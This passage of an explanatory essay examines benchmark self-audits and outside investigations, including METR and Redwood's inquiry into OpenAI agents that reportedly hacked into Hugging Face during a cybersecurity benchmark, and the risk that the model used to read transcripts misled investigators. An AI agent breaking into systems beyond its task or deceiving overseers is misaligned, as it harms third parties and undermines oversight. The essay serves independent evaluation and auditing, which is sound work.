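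This is strong evidence that a team can find serious faults in its own work and admit them. Epoch AI published its warning before corrected scores were ready, kept the old version available, and now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page. But Epoch AI's cautious estimate was too low by a factor of four, and the errors stayed in a prominent benchmark for a year and a half.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

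A team can invite outsiders and still control what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the incident. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

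Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state the terms of their work in unusual detail:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Payment | none, but about $400,000 in free API credits for running an OpenAI model |
| Scope | dates set by OpenAI and seven agreed questions; the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation was excluded |
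| Access | transcripts and interviews with staff; no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the main model involved |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |

The private version of the report contained more than 100 such excerpts, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state on the first page that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but the statement commits the investigators to a specific claim about what is missing.

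The evidence grew because the investigators kept pointing out gaps in it. According to Redwood Research's web version of the report, they began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during their first visit. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was. After a second visit, they warned that the transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis, got a figure of roughly 30%, and invited them back to study a larger set.

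The final set had about 1,300 transcripts. To test how complete it was, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages from a separate record of the agents' communications and looked for the transcript behind each one. They estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Without that separate record, they would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's word.

But OpenAI could have declined to provide more data. After the first visit, the investigators had proposed a broader set of data and offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially chose to have them continue without it, because assembling everything would have taken much longer. A report based on the data available then would have covered less than a third of the activity.

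The investigators also had interests at stake. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. Some of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

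METR believes that thorough investigations need more access than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's list includes complete transcripts, interviews, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further, calling for editorial independence and the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have, and for laws to require this after serious incidents if companies do not agree.

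### Proctored tests and their costs

Third parties can also run the test themselves instead of examining it afterwards. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compare current benchmarks to a take-home exam that students mark themselves. They propose PeerBench, in which a network of outside validators would run each model on secret tasks in a sealed environment and sign the logs. The validators would publish hashes of the tasks and answers in advance, then later reveal a random selection of those tasks and answers so that others could check for changes. Some tasks would be retired and made public after each round. Any developer who paid for the computing could enter.

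This would stop a developer from practising on the tasks, choosing its own exclusion rule after seeing the score, or quietly discarding a bad official run. The developer would pay the same fee whether its model did well or badly. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype, which they intend to complement open benchmarks.

They acknowledge that writing secret tasks and running the tests would take more effort. CORE-Bench gives some idea of how much. Nadgir and colleagues examined 72 old and new candidate tasks and kept 39, or 54%. If a 100-task benchmark replaced a fifth of its tasks every month, it would need 240 new ones a year. If the same share of candidates were kept, the team would have to write about 440 a year.

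Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find. Carlini could challenge CORE-Bench's grading because he could run the tasks himself. Errors lasted longer in FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private. Releasing retired tasks would reveal such errors only later. Wohnig and colleagues criticize existing private benchmarks on the related ground that their owners alone control the tasks and scoring.

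Testing models under identical conditions can also give misleading results. A proctor who required every model to use CORE-Agent would have reported 42% for Opus 4.5, a poor measure of what the model could do.

An outsider could more cheaply rerun the published agent and read a sample of the logs. For the invented benchmark, the rerun would cost about $184, and reading all 100 logs at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. This would catch an exaggerated score or a careless grader, but it would not show whether the developer had practised on the tasks.

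### Which checks need an outsider

A self-audit is credible when readers can repeat its steps instead of trusting the team. Some checks, however, depend on judgement or on records that only the developer has.

| Question | Who can give a credible answer | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team count the passes correctly? | the team | published logs and grader |
| Did a repair fix the known bug? | the team | a public test that the old version fails; scores before and after |
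| Did the team follow its plan? | the team | a plan with an outside timestamp; published logs |
| Are the instructions and the grader fair? | an outsider | the tasks and examples of agents' work |
| Does a borderline trial count as cheating? | an outsider who does not know which agent it was | full logs and the rules of the test |
| Did one agent get more scrutiny than another? | an outsider | a list of the logs that the team read, with reasons |
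| How many runs did the team discard? | an outsider with complete records | automatic run lists and bills |
| Did the model train on the tasks? | an outsider with complete records | the training data |
| When did the team learn of a fault? | an outsider with complete records | internal messages and bug reports |

Automated auditors can help with many of these checks, but someone still has to choose the auditor and decide which of its findings to accept. If the team does both, the result remains a self-audit.

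Outsiders who see only the published logs may be able to show that a fault exists, since one clear example is enough. They cannot show that something never happened, or how often it happened, unless they know what share of the records they have. METR and Redwood could use the transcripts they had at their second visit to prove that the agents had behaved in a certain way, but they could not rule out that an agent had done something worse.

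A developer's assurance that the records are complete is not enough, because the developer may have lost or overlooked some of them. The auditor needs a second source that the benchmark team did not compile, such as a cloud provider's bills, and should check whether a random sample of its entries appears in the logs. If no such source exists, the audit report should give the number of discarded runs as unknown, even if the auditor found none.
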